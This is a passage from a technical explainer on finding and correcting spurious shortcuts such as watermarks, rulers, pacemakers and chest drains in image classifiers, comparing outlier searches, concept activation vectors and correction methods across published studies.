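Without the white-background neuron, the total is six of 35, or 17%. With the looser threshold for DenseNet121, it is eight of 60, or 13%. Bykov and colleagues write that outliers "often correspond to undesired and spurious concepts", and by these counts "often" means roughly one in eight to one in five.

Some of the remaining neurons may not be false alarms, because Bykov and colleagues tested for two kinds of text and could have missed a neuron that detects some other artifact. The share also depends on the chosen threshold.

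A success rate of one in five can still save a lot of work if artifact detectors are rare in the layer. In ResNet18, seven of the 512 neurons (about 1.4%) belong to the group around neuron 154. Six neurons picked at random would include at least one of these seven about 8% of the time, so the ResNet18 result could be luck. The MobileNetV2 result is more convincing, because almost a third of the layer would have to be artifact detectors for 13 randomly picked neurons to include four on average.

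False alarms also take little time to rule out here, because a person can look at the synthetic images of 13 neurons in a few minutes and Chinese characters are easy to recognise. Neurons would take longer to judge if their concepts were as hard to name as those of CLIP's other five outliers.

### Why detecting a watermark does not prove that the network uses it

The probing test measures only activations. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander and Alaoui, 2026) argues that, in image classifiers generally, activations alone cannot reveal what hidden neurons contribute to the output.

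*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows the gap between what can be decoded from a layer and what affects the output, using vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, the researchers could accurately read the count from the vectors that represent the objects, but replacing those vectors with ones from another picture did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors changed the answer, even though the researchers could recover little information about the count from them.

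The ResNet18 layer that Bykov and colleagues searched feeds directly into the output, so each neuron in it, including neuron 154, adds its activation times a weight to the score of every class. Suppose neuron 154 has an activation of 4 on a picture of a wooden crate with a watermark, and its weights are 0.9 for "carton" and 0.1 for "crate". If the scores for these classes are 10.2 and 9.0, the network predicts "carton". Setting the neuron's activation to zero lowers the scores by 3.6 and 0.4, to 6.6 and 8.6, and changes the prediction to "crate". If both weights were 0.5 instead, both scores would fall by 2 and the prediction would stay the same. The neuron's AUC for Chinese characters would be the same in both cases.

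Bykov and colleagues did not report such a test for any flagged neuron. Their closest evidence is that ResNet18 assigned the watermark neurons' synthetic images to "carton" and similar classes, which suggests that the neurons influence those predictions. But these images were generated to activate the neurons as strongly as possible, and a faint watermark in a photograph might have much less influence.

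Switching off a single neuron can also fail to reveal a shortcut. If the six neighbours of neuron 154 pass on the same signal, the network may still predict "carton" when only neuron 154 is off, so the test has to switch off all seven together.

Editing the picture, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem because it captures the watermark's effect through every neuron at once, but it does not reveal which neurons carried the effect. Edited pictures may also look unnatural. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) instead uses real photographs that contain the spurious feature without the object. One set shows bird feeders with no hummingbird, to test whether a classifier still predicts "hummingbird".

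The most informative experiment would combine the two approaches. A researcher would run the network on a picture with and without a watermark and record how much the watermark raises the "carton" score. They would then rerun the watermarked picture while holding neuron 154 and its neighbours at the activations they had without the watermark. If most of the rise disappears, the watermark affects the score mainly through those neurons. If the rise remains, the watermark acts through other neurons. The result would apply only to the feature the researcher chose to edit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and any set of edits covers only some of them.

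In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last feature layer of DenseNet-161 by their sensitivity to the Chinese characters found in watermarks. They then trained a new output layer for Caltech-256, a set of pictures in 256 categories, without the most sensitive neurons. Leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of neurons made the new outputs much less sensitive to the characters, so those neurons had been passing the watermark signal on to the predictions. Leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. But the researchers chose the neurons with the probing test, which requires knowing about the watermarks beforehand, and not by looking for outliers.

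Adding a logo to every truck picture lowered a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the neurons in an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy returned to 85.0% on the pictures with logos and was 85.2% on the original pictures, so ignoring text did not make the classifier less accurate.

This is strong evidence that the classifier's errors depended on neurons that respond to text. Bykov and colleagues had used DORA to search a later layer of the same network, a CLIP ResNet50. None of the six neurons they flagged there was identified as a text detector. CLIP's training rewards reading text, so neurons that respond to it may be too common in that layer to stand out.

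## What have these searches found in medical models?

Searches in medical models have found rulers, band-aids, pen marks, pacemakers and tubes. In most cases the researchers already knew about the artifact or had planted it, so the results mainly show which search methods can find which kinds of artifacts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, which builds on the 2023 paper *Reveal to Revise*, has the fullest comparison.

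### Earlier finds in skin images and hand X-rays

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on two tasks, sorting the ISIC 2019 skin images into eight types of lesion and estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. They looked for shortcuts by inspecting the networks' concepts and clustering the samples.

In the skin networks, the searches found concepts for band-aids, rulers and pen marks. The band-aid pictures also formed a separate cluster. The searches also found that the hand X-ray networks used the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place in the picture to show the side of the body. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks bigger beside a younger child's hand and indicates the child's age. Clustering the samples did not reveal this shortcut.

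The researchers tested whether the networks relied on these artifacts by cutting them out of some pictures and pasting them into others. VGG-16's accuracy on the skin images fell from 80.1% to 71.5% with a band-aid, 71.8% with pen marks and 68.7% with a ruler. On the hand X-rays, the "L" lowered it from 78.6% to 62.2%. Some of this loss may have occurred because the pasted artifacts covered useful parts of the picture.

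They then corrected the skin network for the three artifacts one after another, using a method called Right for the Right Reasons, which continues training with a penalty for sensitivity to the artifact's pixels.

| Artifact | Relevance on the artifact, before and after | Accuracy with the artifact pasted in, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pen marks | 18.4%, 14.6% | 71.8%, 72.4% |
| Band-aid | 45.5%, 15.7% | 71.5%, 74.5% |
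| Ruler | 24.2%, 8.5% | 68.7%, 71.8% |

Accuracy on the original pictures hardly changed, at 79.9%. The relevance of band-aids and rulers fell by about two thirds, but the network regained only about 3 of the 9 to 11 points of accuracy it had lost. Either the pasted artifacts were hiding parts of the lesion, or the network still relied on them more than the heatmaps indicate.

### Four datasets and ten artifacts

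Pahde and colleagues used four datasets for the 2025 comparison. They studied six artifacts already in the data and inserted four more, each into a fixed share of one class's samples.

| Dataset | Task | Real artifacts | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Ruler, band-aid, skin marker (pen marks), reflection | Black circle, as in a view through a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
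| HyperKvasir, 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Disease or no disease | Insertion tube, mainly in "no disease" | Timestamp in 10% of "disease" |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemaker, mainly with an enlarged heart | Higher brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | None studied | Static noise in 50% of recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy |

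Left ventricular hypertrophy is a thickening of the wall of the heart's main pumping chamber. Each ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve channels, called leads. The "noise" was a constant high value in the first second of one lead.

They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on each image dataset, and XResNet50, a one-dimensional relative of ResNet50, on the ECGs. They then tested each network on clean data and on an "attacked" test set with the artifact in every sample. The false positive rate is the share of samples from other classes that the network assigned to the class with the artifact.

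| Inserted artifact | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | False positives, clean | False positives, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Black circle | ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Black circle | ViT | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Timestamp | ResNet50 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
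| Timestamp | ViT | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Brightness | VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Brightness | ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Brightness | ViT | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Static noise | XResNet50 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

All ten networks relied on the inserted artifact. With a black circle in every picture, ResNet50 classified 85% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma. The ECG network's accuracy seems to have barely fallen, probably because it is averaged over 23 conditions. A false positive rate of 43% for one condition would lower that average by only about 0.02.

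The 2025 paper does not run such a test on the real artifacts. The evidence that networks rely on them comes from their relevance and, for three of them, from the pasted artifacts in the 2023 paper.

### Which search found which artifact?

Pahde and colleagues searched one class at a time in three ways. They clustered samples by relevances from inside the network, clustered neurons by relevance, and computed prototypes with PCX. In the table, "outlier" means the artifact's samples or neurons stood apart from the rest. "Group" means they lay together but did not stand apart. A dash means the paper reports no result for the artifact.

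| Artifact | Network | Clustering samples | Clustering neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | – |
| Band-aid | ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | – |
| Skin marker | ResNet50 | Outlier | – | – |
| Reflection | ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | – |
| Insertion tube | VGG16 | Group | Group | Own prototype |
| Pacemaker | VGG16 | Outlier | Outlier | No clear prototype |
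| Black circle | ResNet50 | Outlier | Outlier | Own prototype |
| Timestamp | ResNet50 | Outlier | Group | Own prototype |
| Timestamp | ViT | – | – | Not found |
| Brightness | VGG16 | Outlier | Not found | Own prototype |
| Brightness | ViT | Clear cluster | Not found | Own prototype |
| Static noise | XResNet50 | Group | Outlier | Own prototype |

Clustering the samples worked best. Eight of the ten artifacts stood out and the other two formed groups. When the researchers clustered the neurons, six stood out.

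However, an engineer may get worse results in practice, because Pahde and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they judged the two-dimensional maps by eye. That knowledge makes it easier to recognise a coherent group that does not stand apart from the others. They also do not report how many other clusters someone would have had to inspect before finding the relevant one.

The searches over samples and over neurons also missed different artifacts. The static noise was in half of the recordings of its class, so those samples looked normal, but neurons 125 and 180 stood out. The samples with the brightness artifact formed a clear outlier cluster, but no neuron stood out, and the example pictures for the relevant neurons did not make the brightness visible.

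According to the paper's main text, two dominant artifacts, the timestamp and the static noise, may not be clearly detectable as outlier concepts. The appendix reports that the timestamp's neurons were not clear outliers, but that the samples with a timestamp formed a clear outlier cluster. For the static noise, it describes the neurons as outliers and the samples as normal. Someone who read only the main text could wrongly conclude that clustering neurons fails for the static noise.

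For five of the six artifacts tested, PCX produced a separate prototype in at least one network. The prototype for the static noise covered 50% of the test data, exactly the share of recordings with the noise. The prototype for the insertion tube was harder to interpret because its example pictures all showed a tube, but none of the neurons listed for it did.

Pacemakers appeared in several prototypes. Neuron 436, which seems to respond to pacemakers and similar objects, was relevant to most of these prototypes. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found something similar with a different method. When the researchers asked a general-purpose model to tell normal from abnormal CheXpert images, one of its top concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

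The most worrying failure involves the vision transformer. The timestamp cut its accuracy from 0.93 to 0.42, a larger drop than in the other two networks, yet none of its prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp. The prototypes differed in clinically valid features instead, so a developer who read only them would have had no reason to distrust the network.

Clustering pixel heatmaps worked for the black circle, which always surrounds the lesion, but not for rulers. The ruler pictures that had formed a cluster inside the network were scattered across the map of pixel heatmaps.

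Besides the white hair and bluish tint mentioned earlier, the searches of the skin networks found reddened skin and a second kind of black circle that was already in the data. None of these features was among the ten artifacts, so they are the closest the study comes to finding something unknown. But Pahde and colleagues did not test whether changing them would change the diagnosis, and some may be medically meaningful.

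### From a few pictures to a concept activation vector

A search may return only a few of the affected images. To find the rest and correct the network, researchers fit a concept activation vector in one layer for the artifact, such as the black circle in the skin images.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The lesion neuron responds to dark lesions. The dark-area neuron responds to anything dark, including the circle.

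| Picture | Dark-area neuron | Lesion neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Pale lesion | 1 | 1 |
| Dark lesion | 3 | 3 |
| Pale lesion with circle | 4 | 1 |
| Dark lesion with circle | 6 | 3 |

One way to fit the vector is to train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, to separate pictures with the circle from those without it. Here the best classifier has the vector (1, −1). It subtracts the lesion neuron's activation from the dark-area neuron's, which gives 0 for both pictures without a circle and 3 for both pictures with one.

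The other way is to subtract the average activations without the circle, (2, 2), from those with it, (5, 2). The result, which Pahde and colleagues call a pattern vector, is (3, 0). It describes how adding the circle changes the activations, and it points along the dark-area neuron because only that neuron changes.

The classifier's vector is better for finding circles because it cancels out the darkness of the lesion. A very dark lesion without a circle, with activations of 5 and 5, scores 0 on this vector. Using the dark-area neuron alone, the same lesion scores 5, which is higher than the pale lesion with a circle. The pattern vector is better for removing the circle's effect.

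*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) added artifacts to pictures and measured how the activations of a VGG-16 changed. The average change had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the pattern vector and less than 0.6 with the vectors from classifiers and similar methods. But even pattern vectors can be inaccurate. For reflections on skin images, *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) compared the vectors with the activation change for each picture and found average similarities of 0.62 for the pattern vector and 0.34 for the classifier's.

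### Finding the remaining pictures

With a vector **h** and a picture's activations **a**, the score for the artifact is

$$s = \mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{a}$$

The computer ranks the pictures by this score, and a person inspects the highest-scoring ones that have no artifact label. They correct the labels, fit a new vector and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking on unseen pictures. For the black circle, the vector from the third block of ResNet50 had an AUC of 0.98 and an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.76 and 0.26 for the best single neuron in that block. But in VGG16, a single neuron did about as well as the vector. In the last block of ResNet50, one neuron found pacemakers better than the vector did, with an average precision of 0.95 compared with 0.77.

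The AUC also depends on the layer. In VGG16, the AUC for pacemakers was 0.70 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.98 in the tenth. The paper does not report how the scores depend on the number of pictures used to fit the vector, so it is unclear how well the process would work with only a few initial examples.

Inspection showed that some of the highest-scoring pictures without an inserted circle had natural black circles. Some of the highest-scoring pictures without a ruler or pacemaker label contained a ruler or pacemaker that the earlier annotators had missed.

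As with the watermark neurons, detecting an artifact does not prove that the network uses it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) trained a VGG-16 to classify skin lesions on pictures without the microscope artifact, then examined it with sets of pictures in which the artifact was increasingly common among melanomas. Concept activation vectors still gave the artifact considerable importance. Its importance according to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, rose to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts.

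Their own method measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. By this measure, the artifact's importance was below 1% in the last two layers. For the networks that Pahde and colleagues trained with the circle, the attacked test set is therefore much better evidence that they rely on it than the vector's high AUC is.

### Suppressing the circle

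The simplest correction is a projection, which Anders and colleagues introduced and which requires no further training. It replaces a picture's value along the vector with the average value for pictures without the artifact. If **v** is the vector scaled to length 1 and **z** is the average activation without the artifact, the corrected activations are

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{z})$$

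An alternative is to continue the training with a penalty on how much the output *f* changes when the activations move along the vector:

$$L = \left(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} f \cdot \mathbf{h}\right)^2$$

Suppose the melanoma score in the example is twice the dark-area neuron's activation plus the lesion neuron's activation. The table shows each picture's score before and after correction.

| Picture | Original | Projection, pattern vector | Projection, classifier's vector | Gradient penalty |
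|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale lesion | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Dark lesion | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Pale lesion with circle | 9 | 5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Dark lesion with circle | 15 | 7 | 13.5 | 9 |

In the original network, the circle adds 6 to the score, so a pale lesion with a circle gets the same score as a dark lesion without one. Projection with the pattern vector sets the dark-area neuron to 2 in every picture. This removes the effect of the circle, but it also shrinks the difference between pale and dark lesions from 6 to 2. Projection with the classifier's vector leaves the clean pictures unchanged, but the circle still adds 4.5 to the score.

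The last column assumes that the penalty works perfectly with the pattern vector. The network stops using the dark-area neuron and multiplies the lesion neuron by 3 instead. It can adjust because it continues to learn, whereas a projection leaves the later layers unchanged.

The results for real networks are less tidy. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean pictures, then on pictures with the black circle.

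| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.87, 0.28 | 0.81, 0.27 |
| Pixel penalty (Right for the Right Reasons) | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.51 | 0.77, 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty along the vector | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.86, 0.76 | 0.81, 0.31 |
| Projection | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.82, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.30 |
| Projection only under certain conditions | 0.84, 0.59 | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.81, 0.30 |

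The best result was for ResNet50, where the gradient penalty raised accuracy on pictures with the circle from 0.28 to 0.76 and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.01. The pixel penalty did better than the gradient penalty in VGG16 and the vision transformer. The table shows its results with exact masks of the circle. Masks computed from the concept activation vector covered little more than the circle's border. They worked just as well as the exact masks for VGG16, but for ResNet50 they reached only 0.43 to 0.44, compared with 0.51 for the exact masks.

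A low sensitivity along the vector can be misleading. After the gradient penalty, the vision transformer's measured sensitivity to the circle fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but its accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. The network must still have been using the circle in a way the vector did not capture. A developer therefore has to retest accuracy on images with the artifact after each correction.

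For the ECG network, projection was the best correction. It lowered the false positive rate from 0.43 to 0.02 without reducing the clean accuracy.

### Damage to valid features

Projection cut VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 0.85 to 0.42. Pahde and colleagues call such losses "collateral damage", because the correction also suppresses valid features that overlap with the artifact in the network.

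Bareeva and colleagues studied this problem with three real artifacts in ISIC2019: reflections, band-aids and skin markers. Clean pictures also varied along the artifacts' vectors, so the projection affected them too. Clean pictures with pale skin or white patches, for example, had high values on the vector for reflections. Suppressing all three artifacts lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet18 and from 85.3% to 51.5% for EfficientNet-B0.

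They therefore propose correcting a prediction only under certain conditions, such as when the network has predicted a class associated with the artifact or when a separate detector has found the artifact in the picture. When they required both, accuracy on clean pictures was 83.0% for ResNet18 and 84.4% for EfficientNet-B0, close to the original values.

Conditional projection protects clean pictures but can leave the artifact's effect in place when its conditions are not met. In a test with a reflection added to every picture, VGG16's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with the ordinary projection and 27.4% with the conditional one.

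### Can a language model do the inspection?

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge which of a network's features were spurious. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in CheXpert images. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did.

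They started with a network already trained on X-rays and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 12,288 features. They kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax, whether or not those features were unusual. The language model then scored how likely each one was to be a spurious cue. It picked out features for chest drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image, even when the prompt did not ask specifically about tubes.

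The researchers used these features to find a set of directions and penalized the classifier for relying on them. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of disease and drain, was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Several versions of the correction matched or exceeded 56.0% with the features chosen by the language model.

The language model never saw the drain labels, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 images from which they computed the directions, by disease and drain, and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Both steps require already knowing about the drains. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

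## Why can a dominant shortcut escape an outlier search?

In the chest-drain experiment, every training image of a collapsed lung contained a drain. A classifier that relies on the drain does so for every patient in that class. Relying on the drain is then normal behaviour for the model, so a search for unusual behaviour can miss it.

Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that DORA may fail when undesired behaviour is spread across many neurons, and Pahde and colleagues warn that a dominant shortcut may not stand out among the neurons or among the samples. Neither group works out how dominant a shortcut must be to escape the search. The answer depends on whether the shortcut is dominant because many neurons encode it, because the model uses it in every prediction, or because a large share of the samples contain it.

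### When many neurons carry the shortcut

The Local Outlier Factor compares the density around a neuron with the density around its *k* nearest neighbours. Suppose a layer has *g* shortcut neurons, each at a distance *D* from the nearest ordinary neurons and less than *D* from the other shortcut neurons. An ordinary neuron has its *k* nearest neighbours within a distance *s*, which is smaller than *D*.

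If *g* is no larger than *k*, a shortcut neuron has *g* − 1 neighbours inside its group and has to take the other *k* − *g* + 1 from the ordinary neurons. Its reachability distance from the ordinary neurons is *D*. Its reachability distance from the other shortcut neurons is also *D*, because the formula replaces a short distance with the neighbour's own *k*-distance, and each of those neighbours also has to leave the group to find *k* neighbours. The density around a shortcut neuron is therefore 1/*D*, while the density around an ordinary neuron is 1/*s*. Dividing the average density of the neighbours by the neuron's own density gives

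$$\text{LOF} = \frac{(g-1) + (k-g+1)\,D/s}{k}$$

The table shows the score for *k* = 20 when the shortcut neurons are three times as far away as the usual spacing.

| Number of shortcut neurons | Score of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 |
| 21 or more | 1.0 |

Once the group has more than 20 members, each neuron's neighbours are all inside the group. Its score is then 1, however far the group is from the rest of the layer. Scikit-learn's automatic setting, which flags scores above 1.5, would flag a group of 15 but not a group of 16.

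The formula assumes that all the shortcut neurons are equally far from the ordinary ones, that the ordinary neurons are evenly spaced, and that no shortcut neuron is among an ordinary neuron's nearest neighbours. Real layers are less regular. The ratio of 3 may also be too high. The Extreme-Activation distance cannot exceed 0.71 when no response is negative, so a ratio of 3 requires the ordinary neurons to be 0.24 or less apart. If they are 0.35 apart, a single shortcut neuron could score only about 2, and seven of them about 1.7 each.

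The seven neurons for Chinese characters in ResNet18 show how much the first assumption matters. The formula would give them all the same score, but the search by Bykov and colleagues flagged only one of them, neuron 154, probably because the other six were less isolated. The search flagged only six neurons in total, so it could not have listed all seven.

A larger *k* can help the search detect a large group. With *k* = 50, each of 21 shortcut neurons would score 2.2 instead of 1. But a group of 30 neurons for a legitimate concept, such as dog faces, would then score 1.8 if it were equally far from the other neurons. Searching with several values of *k* therefore finds larger groups but also produces more false alarms.

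A person looking at a map of the layer depends less on *k*, because a separate island of 40 dots is at least as visible as an island of four. In the skin-lesion network with the inserted black circle, Pahde and colleagues describe a "large outlier set" of neurons for the circle's border. The character neurons in MobileNetV2 also formed a distinct cluster on Bykov and colleagues' map. So if a shortcut has many neurons and they form a separate island, an automatic score is more likely to miss it than a person who looks carefully at the map.

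Neither paper varies the number of neurons that carry a shortcut. The closest experiment searched 210 outputs for the ten digit outputs. Ten is well below the usual *k* of 20, so the experiment did not reach the point where the formula predicts that the scores collapse. One could extend it by adding classes of handwritten letters until the odd outputs outnumber *k*.

### When the model uses the shortcut every time

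A single neuron can also escape if the model uses it constantly. In the invented table of six melanomas, the border neuron had relevances of (4, 3, 5, 4, 3, 5). The ruler neuron stood out because it contributed to only two of the pictures. Now add a neuron for a dark frame that one clinic's camera puts around every picture, with relevances of (6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6). Its cosine similarity to the border neuron is

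$$\cos(\text{border}, \text{frame}) = \frac{6 \times 24}{10 \times 14.70} \approx 0.98$$

The frame neuron's similarity to the colour neuron is also 0.98, while the border and colour neurons have a similarity of only 0.95 to each other. The frame neuron is therefore the most typical neuron in the table. It also contributes the most relevance, 38% of the four neurons' total.

The cosine between any neuron and one with constant relevance is the first neuron's mean relevance divided by its root mean square. This ratio is close to 1 for every neuron that the model uses steadily. The border and colour neurons vary in different ways, which separates them from each other. The frame neuron has no variation of its own, so it is close to both.

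The same calculation shows that a shortcut becomes harder to detect as it becomes more common. Suppose a neuron contributes equally to a share *p* of the pictures and nothing to the rest. Its cosine similarity to a neuron that contributes equally to every picture is √*p*, so its distance from that neuron is 1 − √*p*.

| Share of pictures in which the model uses the neuron | Distance from a steady neuron |
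|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.11 |
| 91% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

At 91%, the shortcut neuron is as close to the steady neuron as the border and colour neurons are to each other. There is no sharp threshold, but a neuron used in half the pictures should still be fairly easy to find, while one used in nine out of ten should not.

Adding pictures of other classes does not help. Suppose we add six benign moles without frames, and the melanoma neurons play no part in recognising them. The frame, border and colour neurons then each get six zeros, which leaves the cosines between them unchanged. Ordinary correlation does not help either, because it is undefined for a neuron that never varies.

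Neuron 436 in the chest X-ray network of Pahde and colleagues may be a real case. It appears to respond to pacemakers, and the paper reports that it had high relevance in every prototype for an enlarged heart, so the network seems to have used it for almost the whole class. But the search found a set of outlier neurons for pacemakers in the same layer, so the artifact did not escape. The study did not vary how consistently a model uses a shortcut, and the derivation above remains untested.

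### When half the samples contain the shortcut

When Pahde and colleagues inserted static noise into half of one class of heart recordings, the affected recordings did not stand out from the other recordings, but the neurons for the noise stood out from the other neurons. The same happens in the table of melanomas if three of the six pictures contain a ruler. The rows split into two groups of three, so neither group is small enough to be an outlier. The ruler neuron is still unusual because it is active in only half of the pictures, while the border and colour neurons are active in all of them. Its column is (0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6), which is at a distance of 0.31 from the border neuron and 0.27 from the colour neuron, compared with 0.05 between those two.

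An automatic score may also miss a shortcut that appears in only a small share of a class. If 10% of a class of 1,000 pictures have a timestamp, each of these 100 pictures can have 20 close neighbours among the other 99, and its Local Outlier Factor will be about 1. Pahde and colleagues still saw the timestamp pictures as a clear outlier cluster because they judged the map by eye, and a group of 10% looks small beside the other 90%.

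The timestamp's neurons are harder to explain. A neuron that the network used only for the timestamp would lie at a distance of 0.68 from a steady neuron, yet neurons 60, 499 and 910 formed a coherent group that did not clearly stand apart. The network may also have used them in pictures without a timestamp. A neuron that contributes 3 to ordinary pictures and 6 to those with a timestamp would be only 0.035 from a steady neuron. The paper does not test this explanation or offer another.

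The study includes artifacts in 10%, 20% and 50% of a class, but the artifacts and data differ for each share, and the 50% case also uses a different kind of network. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to prevalence, and Pahde and colleagues say only that the high share was "potentially" the reason the noise looked normal. A cleaner test would insert the same artifact into 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of one class, train a network each time and repeat both searches.

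Such a test would also have to measure the other two causes, because they do not always go together with prevalence. Prevalence is a property of the data, while the number of neurons depends on how the network represents the artifact, and consistency depends on how it uses those neurons. A timestamp in 5% of the pictures could occupy 40 neurons. The Local Outlier Factor over neurons would then miss it, but the pictures would still form a small, visible group. A frame in every melanoma could have just one neuron. Clustering by relevance would then miss it in both the rows and the columns, but DORA, which compares what neurons respond to, might still find it.

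### When the outliers are the samples without the shortcut

If 95% of the melanoma pictures have a dark frame, the unusual ones are the 5% without it. The model has to classify these without its main clue, so they may stand out even though the shortcut does not. However, a person who inspects them will see ordinary skin lesions, and can discover the shortcut only by comparing them with the rest of the class and noticing that the frame is missing.

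*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such exceptions to correct a classifier automatically. The method averages an ordinarily trained network's activations over the samples in each class. It treats a sample as an exception to the shortcut if its activations are closer to another class's average than to that of its own class.

They use a simple model with two classes, such as circles and stars, to derive when this works. Most circles are red and most stars are purple, and a share ρ of each class has its usual colour. Each sample has a shape value of 1 for a circle or −1 for a star, and a colour value of *B* for red or −*B* for purple, so *B* is the strength of the colour relative to the shape.

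With ρ = 0.95 and *B* = 2, the average circle has a colour value of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 and a shape value of 1. The average star has a colour value of −1.8 and a shape value of −1. The table gives the squared distances of two circles from these averages.

| Sample | Position | From the average circle | From the average star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (2, 1) | 0.04 | 18.44 |
| Purple circle | (−2, 1) | 14.44 | 4.04 |

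The purple circle is closer to the stars, so the rule identifies it as an exception. In general, the rule separates the two kinds of circle perfectly if

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$$

which is a simpler form of the condition in the paper. When 60% of the circles are red, the colour has to be at least 2.2 times as strong as the shape. When 95% are red, 1.05 times is enough. The method therefore gets easier as the shortcut becomes more common, whereas a search for the shortcut itself gets harder. But it needs at least a few exceptions. If every circle is red, as every collapsed lung had a drain, there is no purple circle to find.

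To correct the classifier, Li and colleagues average the activations of the usual samples and of the exceptions separately for each class, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In the example, the midpoint between red circles at (2, 1) and purple circles at (−2, 1) is (0, 1), where the colour cancels out. They learn a scaling of each activation that moves samples towards their class's midpoint, which shrinks the colour and preserves the shape. Finally, they train a new output layer on equal numbers of usual and exceptional samples.

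The table shows the worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | Background | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | Gender | 47.2 | 84.3 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Illness in CheXpert X-rays | None specified | 31.2 | 70.2 |

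The correction did not require labels for the shortcut, but it lowered average accuracy in every task, including from 95.6% to 88.7% for hair colour and from 89.8% to 81.9% for the X-rays. On the bird pictures, worst-group accuracy reached only 74.0% when the researchers replaced the two groups with randomly chosen samples, so the distance rule must have produced more useful groups than random selection.

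That is indirect evidence that the exceptions are the samples without the shortcut. A sample can also be closer to another class because it is mislabeled or shows an unusual form of the disease. The method also doesn't identify the shortcut. Li and colleagues inferred the X-ray shortcut from heatmaps, which highlighted medical devices for the original classifier and more clinically relevant areas for the corrected one.

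They also acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker shortcuts. When they made gender the target and hair colour the shortcut, ordinary training already reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%. The correction raised this by 1.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points.

### Can clustering find ten exceptions among 500 images?

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy, which clusters samples by the relevances behind their predictions, can sort a class into pictures with and without the usual shortcut. They used five datasets:

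| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer that has spread there? | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

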